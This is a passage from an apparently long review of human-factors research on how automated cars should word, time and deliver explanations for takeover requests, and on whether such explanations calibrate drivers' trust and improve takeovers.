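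Colley and colleagues conclude that a takeover request only needs to convey that the driver must take over. They favour directing the driver's attention to relevant places, such as the mirrors, over describing the whole scene. They also point out that a car able to detect and describe everything at a construction site might be able to drive through it without a takeover.

Two features of the test could have hidden a benefit of giving reasons. The roadworks were in plain view, and the instructions had already mentioned that the car might hand over control because of a zone it could not pass. Even people whose message contained no reason therefore had a general one before the video began.

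### Reasons of three depths

Avetisyan and colleagues used scenes where the cause was harder to see. They recruited 340 participants online, split them into seven groups and showed them six short videos of an automated car doing something puzzling. In one, the car stops abruptly for no visible reason, and seconds later a pedestrian comes out from behind a bus. In another, it stops some way before a green light and stays there until an emergency vehicle has passed.

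The explanations followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, with each level adding to the text of the one below. For the hidden pedestrian, the perception level read "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension level added "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street", and the projection level added "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian". Each level came either as text or as text with a synthetic voice, and a control group received no explanation. None of these messages names the car's action, so the experiment compares only reasons of different depth with each other and with no explanation.

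When the experimenters froze the video and asked questions, participants answered much better with an explanation than without one. The level of explanation, counting none as a level, accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Nearly all of that came from the difference between some explanation and none. The three depths of explanation did not differ reliably from one another, so a short label of what the car had detected was enough to improve scores.

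Trust was highest at the comprehension level, significantly higher than with no explanation, the perception level alone or all three levels, but the depth of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trust. Mental workload was also highest at the comprehension level. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these viewers were working out what the message meant, and that this effort came with greater trust. They acknowledge that the third level probably added little, because anyone who reads that a running pedestrian intends to cross can already foresee a collision.

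The explanations may have improved answers partly because of their wording. In the practice scene, the correct answer to the comprehension question was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", which is almost the text of the comprehension message for the hidden pedestrian. If the scored questions followed the same pattern, some viewers could have picked the option that resembled the message. Copying cannot explain the whole improvement, because people who saw only the first line did about as well as those who saw all three. Still, because some viewers may have copied, a quarter of the variation seems too high an estimate of the explanations' effect on awareness of the road.

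### Where the three experiments agree

All three experiments suggest that making the message longer soon stops helping, at least in drivers' opinion. The Stanford students apparently felt worse when the car gave both the action and the reason, the viewers of the construction site rated longer requests no higher than short ones, and Avetisyan's participants trusted the longest explanation less than the middle one.

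Any information usually gets better ratings than none, and the differences between designs are comparatively small. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of visualising critical situations with 20 people in virtual reality. Every design raised trust and perceived safety compared with no visualisation, but the designs hardly differed from one another. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), 23 participants in a driving simulator preferred an advance notice and a spoken explanation to a bare beep. The Stanford how message is an exception, since students reportedly disliked it.

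The experiments disagree on whether a reason helps people understand the scene, perhaps largely because they compared different things. Avetisyan and colleagues compared an explanation with silence, so the gain they found includes the benefit of simply being alerted. Colley and colleagues compared a demand to take over with the same demand plus a reason, and the reason added nothing. The choice of scene may also matter, since a driver can find roadworks by looking up but cannot see a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. This fits the idea that reasons work by guiding attention.

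Koo and colleagues studied a different situation, in which students steered throughout and the car intervened only by braking in emergencies. A lapse of attention could therefore show up in their steering, whereas participants in the two online studies had no steering wheel. No one in any of the three experiments was reading e-mail or had to take over from a car that was driving itself, so none of the experiments measured how well people take over. Experiments that measure takeovers can give different results. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), for example, drivers reacted fastest to a plain alarm.

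Koo's conclusion against the how message comes from a case in which the action is obvious. The driver feels the brakes a second later, so the message adds little. At the edge of a Level 3 car's operational design domain, it is much less obvious whether the car will hold its lane, slow down or stop. Avetisyan and colleagues describe a Level 3 experiment by Du and colleagues in which drivers found messages about the car's next action useful and easy to use, with or without a reason attached. A how message may therefore be worth including when the driver can't predict what the car will do.

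### Speech or display?

The Stanford experiment had no display alongside the voice, so it cannot show which channel is better. Colley and colleagues could compare them because they tested each warning with and without speech. Averaged over the four levels of detail, people who only saw the display answered 1.44 questions correctly, and those who also heard speech answered 1.39. Colley and colleagues write in their discussion that adding speech significantly reduced what people took in, but the significant effect in their results is that of the level of detail, and the 0.05 difference is negligible. They recommend using sound to alert the driver and the display to give the information.

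Avetisyan and colleagues found a small benefit of speech. Participants who heard the explanations as well as reading them gave slightly more correct answers, but the channel accounted for less than 1% of the variation and had no effect on trust. People were more satisfied with the longest explanation when a voice also read it out, but more satisfied with the two shorter ones when they were text only. Avetisyan and colleagues draw on the theory that seeing and hearing use partly separate mental resources, so adding speech makes a long message easier to absorb but may be an annoying repetition of a short one.

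The review of 59 studies reaches the compatible conclusion that combining channels works best when each carries different information, and that people otherwise prefer the display alone. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving*, tried one such division in a racing simulator. Their 41 participants, all new to racing, watched an automated car drive laps of a track and then drove the track themselves. For one group, a green line on the track showed where to drive while a voice gave the reasons, for instance that the car was moving to the left edge "to decrease the traction needed to get around the curve". The researchers kept the reasons spoken because they judged them too complex for simple graphics. Both the type of information and its channel affected how well people drove afterwards, and the researchers advise designers to choose the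 channel to suit the content. Only that general advice carries over to takeover requests, because learners who just watch and listen can take in far more than a driver with seconds to react.

Online experiments probably also understate the value of sound. Their participants were already looking at the screen where the text appeared, but the driver of a Level 3 car may be looking at a phone and would miss silent text. *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers’ Takeover Performance* reports a simulator experiment with 18 visually and mentally distracted drivers. A symbol with speech was the easiest combination to understand but was difficult to notice, while vibration with speech alerted drivers effectively. A vibration can alert a driver who is looking away, while speech gives the reason.

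## When should the reason be given?

In the Stanford experiment, the voice spoke about a second before the car braked, which is long enough for "Obstacle ahead" and little else. A takeover request usually leaves more time, but not much more. At 80 km/h a car covers 22.2 metres a second, so a ten-second time budget amounts to 222 metres of road. A voice that speaks two and a half words a second uses up that distance as follows:

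| Message | Speaking time | Road covered | Road left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please take over control now." | 2 s | 44 m | 178 m |
| "Please take over control now. Lane markings not visible ahead." | 4 s | 89 m | 133 m |
| "Please take over control now. This car steers by painted lines. The lines ahead are missing, so it cannot hold its lane on this road." | 10 s | 222 m | 0 m |

All three messages start with the demand, so a driver can respond before the voice finishes. But the trigger cue in the second message adds two seconds of speech, and the reason explanation in the third adds eight seconds, ending just as the car reaches its limit.

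Most drivers would already be steering by then. Wiehr and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds to take over and reacted after about three. Getting properly ready takes longer. Another study they cite allows drivers 7 to 8 seconds to look at the road, put their hands and feet in place and press a button to confirm, or 12 to 15 seconds if they also glance at the mirrors and instruments. At 80 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in 15 seconds, which is 50% more than the whole budget.

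Higher speeds leave even less time for a message. At 130 km/h, a car with the shortest sensor range the United Nations rule allows would reach the point where the lines are missing at about the time the four-second message ended.

Designers therefore split the message, as Matsuo and colleagues did in an experiment, and put only the trigger cue in the request. The car could give the reason before it acts, afterwards, or whenever the driver asks.

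### Before the car acts or after

*Look Who's Talking Now* compared these moments directly. At the University of Michigan, 32 people with an average age of 27 sat in a Nissan saloon surrounded by screens. The simulated car was at Level 4, one step above Level 3, so nobody had to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did something unexpected three times, such as changing lanes or pulling over.

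On one drive the car gave no explanation. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained each action within a second afterward, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." On the fourth, it gave its reason and then asked for approval seven seconds later, as in "Unclear lane lines, reroute?"

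Participants gave the car reliably higher trust ratings when it explained an action beforehand than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked for approval (p = 0.04). They also liked the car better with early explanations than with none or with requests for approval. Explanations given afterwards apparently did little for trust, since average trust across the drives with early and late explanations was no higher than on the drive without any (p = 0.48).

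Asking for approval brought mixed results. When participants ranked the four drives by trust at the end of the session, they placed the drive where the car asked for approval level with the one where it explained itself early, and well above the other two. Asking did worse in the ratings after each drive, and participants judged the car less intelligent when it asked than when it explained itself in advance. The researchers suggest that asking may make the car seem indecisive.

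Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed reliably between the drives. Both were already low, workload averaging 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20 and anxiety 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants were sitting in a laboratory with nothing to do and knew they were safe, so they had little anxiety for an explanation to reduce.

The experiment does not separate the effect of an explanation's timing from the effect of the events, which weakens its main result. According to the published list, each kind of explanation came with its own set of events. The drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, whereas the drive with early ones had an oversized vehicle, a traffic jam to avoid and a police car approaching from behind. An abrupt stop ahead could lower trust in a car regardless of when the car explains it. The result is still plausible, because only an advance warning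 can prevent a surprise.

Seven seconds is also a long lead time, because a car at 80 km/h travels 156 metres in that time and must choose its action at least that far ahead. It can decide that early for a lane change or a detour, but not for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus.

### Thirty seconds' notice of a handover

Wiehr and colleagues gave drivers still more warning, this time before a real handover. Their 23 participants played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove through a city towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled that they should take over. Meanwhile another road user posed a hazard, for instance by swerving between lanes or carrying a loose load.

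Every driver experienced four versions. One had only the beep, and another followed the beep with a spoken explanation. In the other two, the car spoke 30 seconds before the zone, giving either a general notice that a request would come in 15 seconds or a notice that included the explanation. The explanation described the other vehicle's behaviour, gave a possible cause ("The driver may be ill or drunk") and included an instruction to take over before the construction zone.

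| Version | Average rank (1 = best, 4 = worst) | Time pressure (0–20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early general notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Drivers ranked both versions with the early warning reliably above both versions without it. Adding the explanation made much less difference. It improved the early warning's average rank only from 1.87 to 1.70, which could easily be chance (p = 0.65), and it did not reliably improve the beep's rank after correction for multiple comparisons.

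Time pressure was the only one of twelve questionnaire scales that differed between the versions. Wiehr and colleagues emphasise that drivers felt most rushed with the beep alone. The general notice's score of 2.48 is more striking, as it is less than half that of any other version. With the explanation added, the score rose to 5.35, nearly as high as when the explanation came after the beep.

The explanation's length probably accounts for this. Its English translation has 35 words, which take about 14 seconds to say at the speaking rate used above. If it were played after the beep, it would fill almost the whole 15-second window, and one driver recalled understanding the request to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me." If it were played early, it would use up most of the extra time the notice was meant to provide. Although 13 drivers ranked the early explanation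 first, eight complained that it took too long or contained too much.

These opinions come from 23 people in their twenties who each tried every version once. Wiehr and colleagues had planned for 48, but the pandemic closed the university. They report no takeover times, so we can't tell from the table whether anyone drove more safely. But they cite earlier experiments in which an early sound led drivers to look at the road more and put their other task aside sooner, so a general notice probably affects drivers' behavior as well as their opinions.

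A car can give 30 seconds' notice only of events it knows about that far ahead, which is 667 metres at 80 km/h. Maps and traffic services can supply the position of a construction site, but they cannot predict that a driver will run a red light, as Wiehr and colleagues acknowledge. The swerving car in their test is closer to the unpredictable kind of event. They propose that cars could warn one another of erratic drivers, which would work only if enough owners agreed to share data.

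### On request or unasked

Another way to save time is to let the driver decide whether to hear the reason, as General Motors does with the Super Cruise button. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested this idea with 30 drivers in a Level 3 simulator in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. The voice came from a small humanoid robot. A "proactive" robot said what was happening or what to do and then immediately why. An "on-demand" robot said only the "what", and the driver could ask for "more information" up to twice per event.

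Most drivers rarely asked for information. Nine of the 30 never did, and only three asked at every event. Drivers commented that requesting information during a takeover could be dangerous. Eighteen preferred the proactive robot, mainly because it gave them extra information and saved them time. The other twelve found the on-demand robot less distracting and liked the sense of control. Drivers reported slightly more effort with the on-demand robot but rated it as faster and found it easier to know how to use.

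Takeover time did not differ significantly between the proactive and on-demand robots (p = 0.91). Taylor and colleagues measured it from the end of the words "please take over", so they would have missed a delay caused by anything before those words. Every driver also used the proactive robot first. Practice usually makes takeovers faster, so it may have offset a delay with the on-demand robot on the second drive.

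Accuracy mattered more than timing here. Half the drivers had robots that gave wrong information a third of the time, and these drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for the rest. At 80 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in the extra time.

Taylor and colleagues also found that drivers obeyed the on-demand robot less often when it was inaccurate, whereas accuracy made no difference with the proactive robot. They conclude that a full explanation may hide a system's unreliability. But drivers refused only nine of about 240 requests, and judging by the published statistics, the difference comes from four drivers who refused at least once. Refusing was safe in the simulator because the car then avoided the obstacle itself. A real Level 3 car that asks for help may be unable to do that, so obeying even an unreliable one is usually wise.

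The study did not test a takeover request with no reason available, so it does not show whether drivers needed a reason. It does suggest that few drivers will get the reason if they have to ask for it.

### All the time or only when it matters

If drivers will not ask, the designers have to decide which events deserve an explanation. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) studied this question on real roads, with passengers who saw added graphics through mixed-reality equipment. One display marked the objects that the car had detected, such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Another used a neural network trained on crash recordings to produce a heat map of dangerous areas. A third combined the two. Each appeared either all the time or only when the risk was high.

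Passengers did best with the display that marked objects, which improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental burden, even though it gave no reasons for the car's actions. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory of one of the researchers, reports that the constant version reduced anxiety, while the combined display also raised confidence when it appeared occasionally. Kim and colleagues recommend timing explanations by level of risk mainly for passengers who are overwhelmed with information.

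The constant display of detected objects was among the most successful explanations in this study, so Atakishiyev and colleagues oversimplify when they summarise it as evidence that users prefer explanations in critical situations to a constant stream. The display probably succeeded because of its content and its visual channel. A passenger can ignore outlines on a windscreen, but a voice that describes every bicycle would soon become irritating.

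*When2Talk* tested spoken announcements with 41 people aged 19 to 30, who wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a fully automated car. They watched the road, used a phone with occasional breaks or watched a video. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, a selective policy fixed in advance, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and the passenger's activity. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, with the immediate policy first and the selective policy second.

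| Event | Passenger | Selective policy | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone, with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone, with breaks | 20 s delay | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
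| Blocked drop-off point | Watching video | 20 s delay | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Passengers found the two delayed messages less interrupting and more appropriate than immediate ones, and about as useful. Giving no message avoided the interruption but was less successful, because passengers missed being told about a pedestrian or a work zone even though they were watching the road and could see both.

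Their comments help to explain this. Several passengers took a message as proof that the car had noticed the hazard, and silence left them guessing. They did not need much, though. One wrote, "a short acknowledgment is enough for me." The less passengers had trusted automated cars before the experiment, the less satisfied they were with the selective policy (the correlation between prior trust and appropriateness was 0.79). Average trust did not differ between the two policies.

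The emergency vehicle is a check on these ratings, because both policies played the same recording at the same moment. Passengers still rated the recording slightly more interrupting under the selective policy (p = 0.036), perhaps because a message stands out more in a quiet car. A difference of half a point between the policies may therefore mean little, but the gaps of about two points for the silent events are much too large to dismiss. Each event had only one alternative, so the experiment cannot show whether a delayed message about the work zone would have done better than silence.

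Prediction may eventually replace fixed rules of this kind. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *TimelyTale*, recorded when passengers on real roads wanted an explanation, in a car with a hidden human driver. The car's movements and the passenger's bodily signals best predicted those moments. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, add that passengers need to know what the car is doing rather than why. That conflicts with the Stanford result, but the Stanford students were steering, and back-seat passengers with nothing to do may want different things.

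### Reassurance, takeover and learning

To reassure the driver, the car should give its message before it acts or keep a display visible throughout. A few words a few seconds ahead are enough, and people may want them even when they can see the event. People who trust the car least want its messages most, so a setting for how much it explains seems better than one policy for everybody. All of this evidence comes from people who never had to drive.

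Drivers benefit from a general warning as soon as the car knows it will hand over control. The takeover request itself has room only for the demand and at most a short cue to the reason. If the car knows about roadworks half a minute before the request, it can put the cue in the early warning, where the extra two seconds do no harm. A 35-word reason seems to burden drivers at either moment, and drivers usually won't hear a reason they have to ask for.

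A reason meant for learning should wait until the driver has settled. Wiehr and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control after a handover, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 889 metres. A good moment might be when the driver hands control back to the car, because the driver can then pay attention and there is a takeover to explain. Late explanations did little for trust in the Michigan study, and the same paper describes an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which explanations after a takeover request did not raise trust either. However, the drivers in that experiment felt they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better.

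## Do reasons make drivers trust the car, and is that trust deserved?

In the Michigan simulator, people trusted the car more when it explained an action in advance than when it stayed silent. Körber, Prasch and Bengler explained takeover requests after the event and found no increase in trust. More trust is better only if the car deserves it, so these results alone don't show that the first approach succeeded and the second failed.

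### A truthful reason can lower trust

Suppose the car in the motorway example handles 99% of stretches with fresh lines unaided, but only 20% of stretches with missing lines. Its driver expects it to handle 90% of both. The table uses these invented figures to compare two messages, a general reassurance and a truthful reason. The error is the average gap between the success rate the driver expects and the car's actual rate.

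| | Fresh lines | Missing lines | Average trust | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the car manages | 99% | 20% | – | – |
| Driver's expectation before any message | 90% | 90% | 90% | 39.5 points |
| After "Everything is under control" | 97% | 97% | 97% | 39.5 points |
| After "Lane markings not visible" | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 7 points |

The reassurance raises trust by seven points without making it more accurate, because it moves the driver's expectation towards the truth on fresh lines and away from the truth by the same amount on bare asphalt. The truthful reason lowers average trust by almost a third and removes most of the error. A researcher who asked this driver for only one overall trust rating would conclude that only the reassurance had worked.

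According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers usually test whether trust is appropriate by changing how trustworthy the machine is and measuring how much people rely on it. Most experiments on cars that explain themselves instead change only the car's message and ask people to rate their trust.

### Forty drivers and three takeovers

In a 2018 driving simulator experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, 40 participants each experienced three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Half received an explanation after each takeover request, and the other half received none. All participants rated their trust before and after each takeover, and their acceptance of the system before and after the drive.

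Acceptance was equally high before and after the drive in both groups. Among drivers without explanations, trust did not change after any of the three takeovers. Among drivers with explanations, trust fell after the takeover caused by roadworks. The drivers with explanations also reported a better understanding of how the system worked and why it had handed over control. The researchers conclude that explanations affected neither trust nor acceptance but increased perceived understanding.

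With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so explanations could have raised or lowered trust by a moderate amount without the researchers noticing. The fall after the roadworks is also uncertain because it was the only change in six before-and-after comparisons. Unless the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such change about one time in four.

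If the fall in trust is real, it may show that drivers were adjusting their trust to what the system could do. Drivers who received explanations had learned that the system couldn't handle roadworks, so they had good reason to expect less of it at the next ones. Drivers who received no explanations had also just taken over at roadworks, yet they rated the car as highly as before.

However, the car had also correctly recognised a situation it could not handle and called the driver, as drivers of a Level 3 car depend on it to do. A well-informed driver could therefore leave the roadworks trusting the car's steering less and its warnings more, and a single trust score would mix the two. The score also would not show whether the driver's doubt was confined to roadworks or had spread to clear motorway, where it would be misplaced.

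To find out whether drivers' trust was deserved, the experimenters would have had to compare the ratings with the car's actual ability in each situation. They also measured only how well drivers felt they understood the system. They could have tested actual understanding by asking drivers whether the car would hand over control in new situations, such as heavy rain or a worn lane line. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the explanations gave drivers confidence in a wrong picture of the system.

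### Telling drivers about failures in advance

Before setting off, drivers can also learn why failures happen. Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University tested this in 2019 in the second of two simulator studies. In both, participants played a game on a tablet while a Level 3 car overtook other vehicles on a motorway. The simulation paused after each manoeuvre so they could rate their trust from 1 to 7.

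The first study, with 31 people, measured how trust changes without advance information. Trust rose as the car kept driving well. After the first takeover, the average rating dropped from 5.52 to 5.28 and then returned to 5.52. After a second takeover, trust fell and did not recover before the session ended. Half the participants also experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled, slowed and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust dropped from 5.69 to 5.06 but recovered to 5.74 by the next rating.

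The second study removed the takeovers and divided 47 people into four groups. Two groups learned beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and cause an emergency stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The other two learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. One group from each pair then had a malfunction during the drive. The table shows how trust changed around that point.

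| Advance information | Malfunction | Before | Just after | Next rating | End of drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Yes | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Detailed | Yes | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Little | No | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Detailed | No | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

The malfunction temporarily lowered trust among people with little information, but did not significantly lower it among those with detailed information. Kraus and colleagues infer that people are less disappointed by a weakness they already know about, and recommend tutorials that explain a system's limits.

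However, information that prevents a fall in trust does not necessarily calibrate it. If the information had corrected an inflated opinion of the car, the informed groups should have started with lower trust. Their initial trust averaged 5.19, compared with 5.33 for the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.63). Calibration should also widen the gap in trust between a car that malfunctions and one that does not. By the end of the drive, that gap was 0.26 points among people with little information and 0.08 among those with detailed information.

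This is weak evidence against calibration, because the groups had only 11 to 13 people and one safe stop reveals little about a car's reliability. The design also cannot separate the effect of the explanation about reflections from that of the practice stop. Perhaps people kept trusting the car only because they had already seen it stop safely.

### Showing drivers what the car detects

A car can show its driver what it has recognised instead of stating a reason. *Semantic segmentation* assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class, such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and a display can then colour those objects in the driver's view. If a cyclist is not coloured, the driver can see that the car may have missed them. In principle, such a display should raise trust in good recognition software and lower it in bad software.

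Colley, Eder and colleagues tested the idea in two online studies (*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, 2021). In the first, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated city drive. One version had no colouring, and the others coloured objects either on a tablet in the car or directly on the scene, as an augmented-reality windscreen would. Some coloured only moving road users, and others also coloured signposts. The simulated colouring had no errors.

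Trust averaged 4.29 without colouring, about 4.6 with the two tablet versions, and 5.17 with the fullest augmented-reality version. That version scored significantly higher than the tablet versions, but its advantage over no display was not quite significant (p = 0.051).

For the second study, the researchers filmed a real drive through the centre of Ulm from the passenger seat. They ran real recognition software on the film and left its mistakes in, so the colours flickered where the software was uncertain. The 41 viewers gave almost identical trust ratings with and without the colours, 3.32 and 3.31. They felt more aware of the situation with the colours, scoring 21.0 on a questionnaire instead of 16.6.

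The studies fit what calibration predicts, since perfect recognition appeared to raise trust and flawed recognition did not. But they also differed in their participants, footage and viewpoint, and any of these differences could explain the contrast. A cleaner test would show everyone the same drive and vary only how often the software makes mistakes.

One viewer described calibration, commenting that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the system too much without it. Most viewers seem to have reacted differently. On average, they rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher with the display, even though it made the car's errors visible. Without the colours they had no direct sign that the car had noticed anyone, so even a flickering outline may have reassured them.

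Colley and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with displays that showed how uncertain the car was. Helldin and colleagues found that drivers who saw the uncertainty trusted the car less and took over more quickly. Beller and colleagues found that drivers trusted the car more when a symbol marked its limits, and had more time to spare when they took over. The handover improved in both experiments, although trust fell in one and rose in the other, so a trust rating alone is a poor guide to whether a display makes driving safer.

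### Learning from the car's mistakes

Drivers may not need explanations to calibrate their trust if they see the car fail often enough. For *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues showed 42 students videos of an automated car without explaining its behaviour. Half the students first watched ten videos in which the car always succeeded, and the other half watched ten in which it always failed. They then watched three sessions of 20 videos, in which the car failed one, four or six times per session.

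The students rated their trust after each of the 20 videos. Trust was reliably higher when the car was 95% accurate than when it was 80% accurate, and higher at 80% than at 70%. The ten introductory videos had little lasting effect on the ratings. Students who had watched ten failures rated their trust at an average of 1.84 out of 7, but this rose to 3.95 after the first video of the 95% session.

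Ayoub and colleagues also collected what they call behavioural measures. Each video paused for nine seconds before the critical moment, and the students had to say whether they would take over. They could change their answer after seeing what the car did. Neither their first choices nor their changes of mind differed reliably between the three accuracy levels. Both depended on the introductory videos, and students who had watched ten successes agreed with the car more often.

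Those measures are difficult to interpret because a high score can come from blind trust or from good judgement. The researchers counted agreement when a student let the car drive and it succeeded, or chose to take over and it failed. Someone who always let the car drive would agree with it in 19, 16 and 14 of the 20 videos at the three accuracy levels, while someone who foresaw every failure would agree in all 20 at every level.

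The students may also have been able to tell from the weather when the car would fail. The car failed only in bad weather, such as fog or snow, and succeeded in such weather in just three videos. A student who took over whenever the weather was bad would have been right nearly every time, whatever the car's accuracy.

Ordinary drivers will seldom have as much evidence as these students. If a car mishandles one set of roadworks in a thousand, a driver who passes 200 a year would see it fail about once every five years, too rarely to learn from experience. Reasons could be most valuable in such a car, because a driver can learn from "Lane markings not visible" without seeing the car drift out of its lane.

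### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can write much fuller explanations than a fixed list of labels allows. Kim and Park (2025), in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance*, connected image-recognition software to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and tested whether its explanations raised trust. They showed 45 drivers, each with at least five years of experience, three dangerous scenes: an overturned truck blocking a lane, a car rolling over after hitting a loose wheel, and a collision in snow.

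The participants first filled in a trust questionnaire. They then described each scene and proposed at least two responses, read the system's description and advice, and filled in the questionnaire again. The advice was sensible but general, such as to slow down, switch on the hazard lights and keep a safe distance.

The average trust score rose from 50.70 to 59.97. If these are sums over the questionnaire's 19 five-point items, the average answer moved from about 2.7 to 3.2, or from just below neutral to just above it. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but there was no comparison group. People may trust any system more after seeing it for the first time and finding it competent, however it communicates.

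The participants may also have trusted the system because it agreed with them. Two experts rated its descriptions as very similar to the participants' own, averaging 4.20 out of 5, and its advice as moderately similar, at 3.38. Kim and Park did not vary how accurate the descriptions were, so they cannot show whether trust would have dropped if the system had described the wrong vehicle. The system described scenes and gave advice but did not drive, so it never had to explain its own actions as an automated car would.

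Mistakes in a car's explanations may lead people to misjudge its driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a dissertation that includes a simulated driving study with 232 people, found that wrong explanations lowered confidence in the car's driving even though the driving stayed the same.

### What drivers report and what they do

Most of these studies measured trust only with questionnaires. The table also includes the robot experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

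| Study | How the researchers measured trust | Did reliability vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Körber, Prasch and Bengler | Questionnaire | No |
| Kraus and colleagues | Questionnaire | One malfunction or none |
| Colley and colleagues | Questionnaire | Not within either study |
| Kim and Park | Questionnaire | No |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Questionnaire and stated takeover choices | Car handled 95%, 80% or 70% of situations |
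| Taylor and colleagues | Questionnaire and obedience to takeover requests | Information was 100% or 67% accurate |

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still relies on a single overall rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and ability, and that the trust people report can differ from the trust they demonstrate. The last two studies in the table both found such a gap, but in opposite directions. In the experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, trust ratings changed with the car's reliability but stated choices did not. Taylor and colleagues found no difference in questionnaire trust between drivers given accurate and inaccurate information, but the two groups behaved differently during takeovers.

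People's readiness to act may change without their safety ratings showing it. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), specific explanations led passengers to think more about taking over than vague ones did, but perceived safety and anxiety did not differ reliably.

Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. *Do you trust me?* describes a test in which a hidden experimenter in the back seat played the part of the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did nothing when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. The researchers took this as a sign of trust and cite earlier studies linking high trust with inaction and slow takeovers. But a driver who is startled or has no time to respond may also do nothing.

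Where drivers look is another clue. *great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, an article by the vehicle-testing company DEKRA, reports an experiment in which people wearing eye-tracking glasses read or wrote e-mails in a Level 3 car. They spent about ten percent more time watching the traffic after a takeover request, whether the request was understandable or unfounded.

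To detect calibration, experimenters need to compare what drivers do where the car copes with what they do where it fails. One simple measure is

$$D = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{car copes}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{car fails})$$

where *P* is the share of occasions on which the driver relies on the car, for instance by leaving the automation on. A driver who always relies on the car scores 0, and so does one who never does. A driver who relies on it only where it copes scores 1.

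Suppose a driver leaves the automation on for 95 of 100 good stretches and 90 of 100 bad ones, which gives a *D* of 0.05. After a month of truthful reasons, the driver leaves it on for 90 good stretches and 30 bad ones, and *D* is 0.60. Total use has fallen from 92.5% to 60% of stretches, so a maker who measured only use would see this as a loss. Ayoub and colleagues could have made such a comparison, because they asked about taking over both in videos where the car failed and in videos where it coped, but the weather would have inflated the score.

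The behaviour that experimenters should measure to judge whether trust is well calibrated depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, they should check whether the driver corrects the steering before the car drifts and leaves it alone when the car is steering well. At Level 3, a driver who keeps reading on a worn stretch of road is not making a mistake if the car reliably asks for help in time. Signs of well-calibrated trust at this level would be glancing up when the lane lines begin to fade and waiting until after roadworks to switch the system on.

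## Do reasons help drivers take over control?

Even a driver who trusts the car as much as it deserves must take over when the car hands back control, for example to steer past roadworks. Researchers judge takeovers by how soon drivers act and how well they drive afterwards. Experiments often find that giving reasons affects these two outcomes differently, partly because researchers measure them in different ways.

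### When does the clock stop?

Takeover time starts with the takeover request, but researchers disagree about when it ends. The international standard ends it at the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found two interpretations of that phrase. Some researchers count manual driving as starting when the driver first touches the wheel or presses a button to switch to it. Others count it from a deliberate input, generally a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

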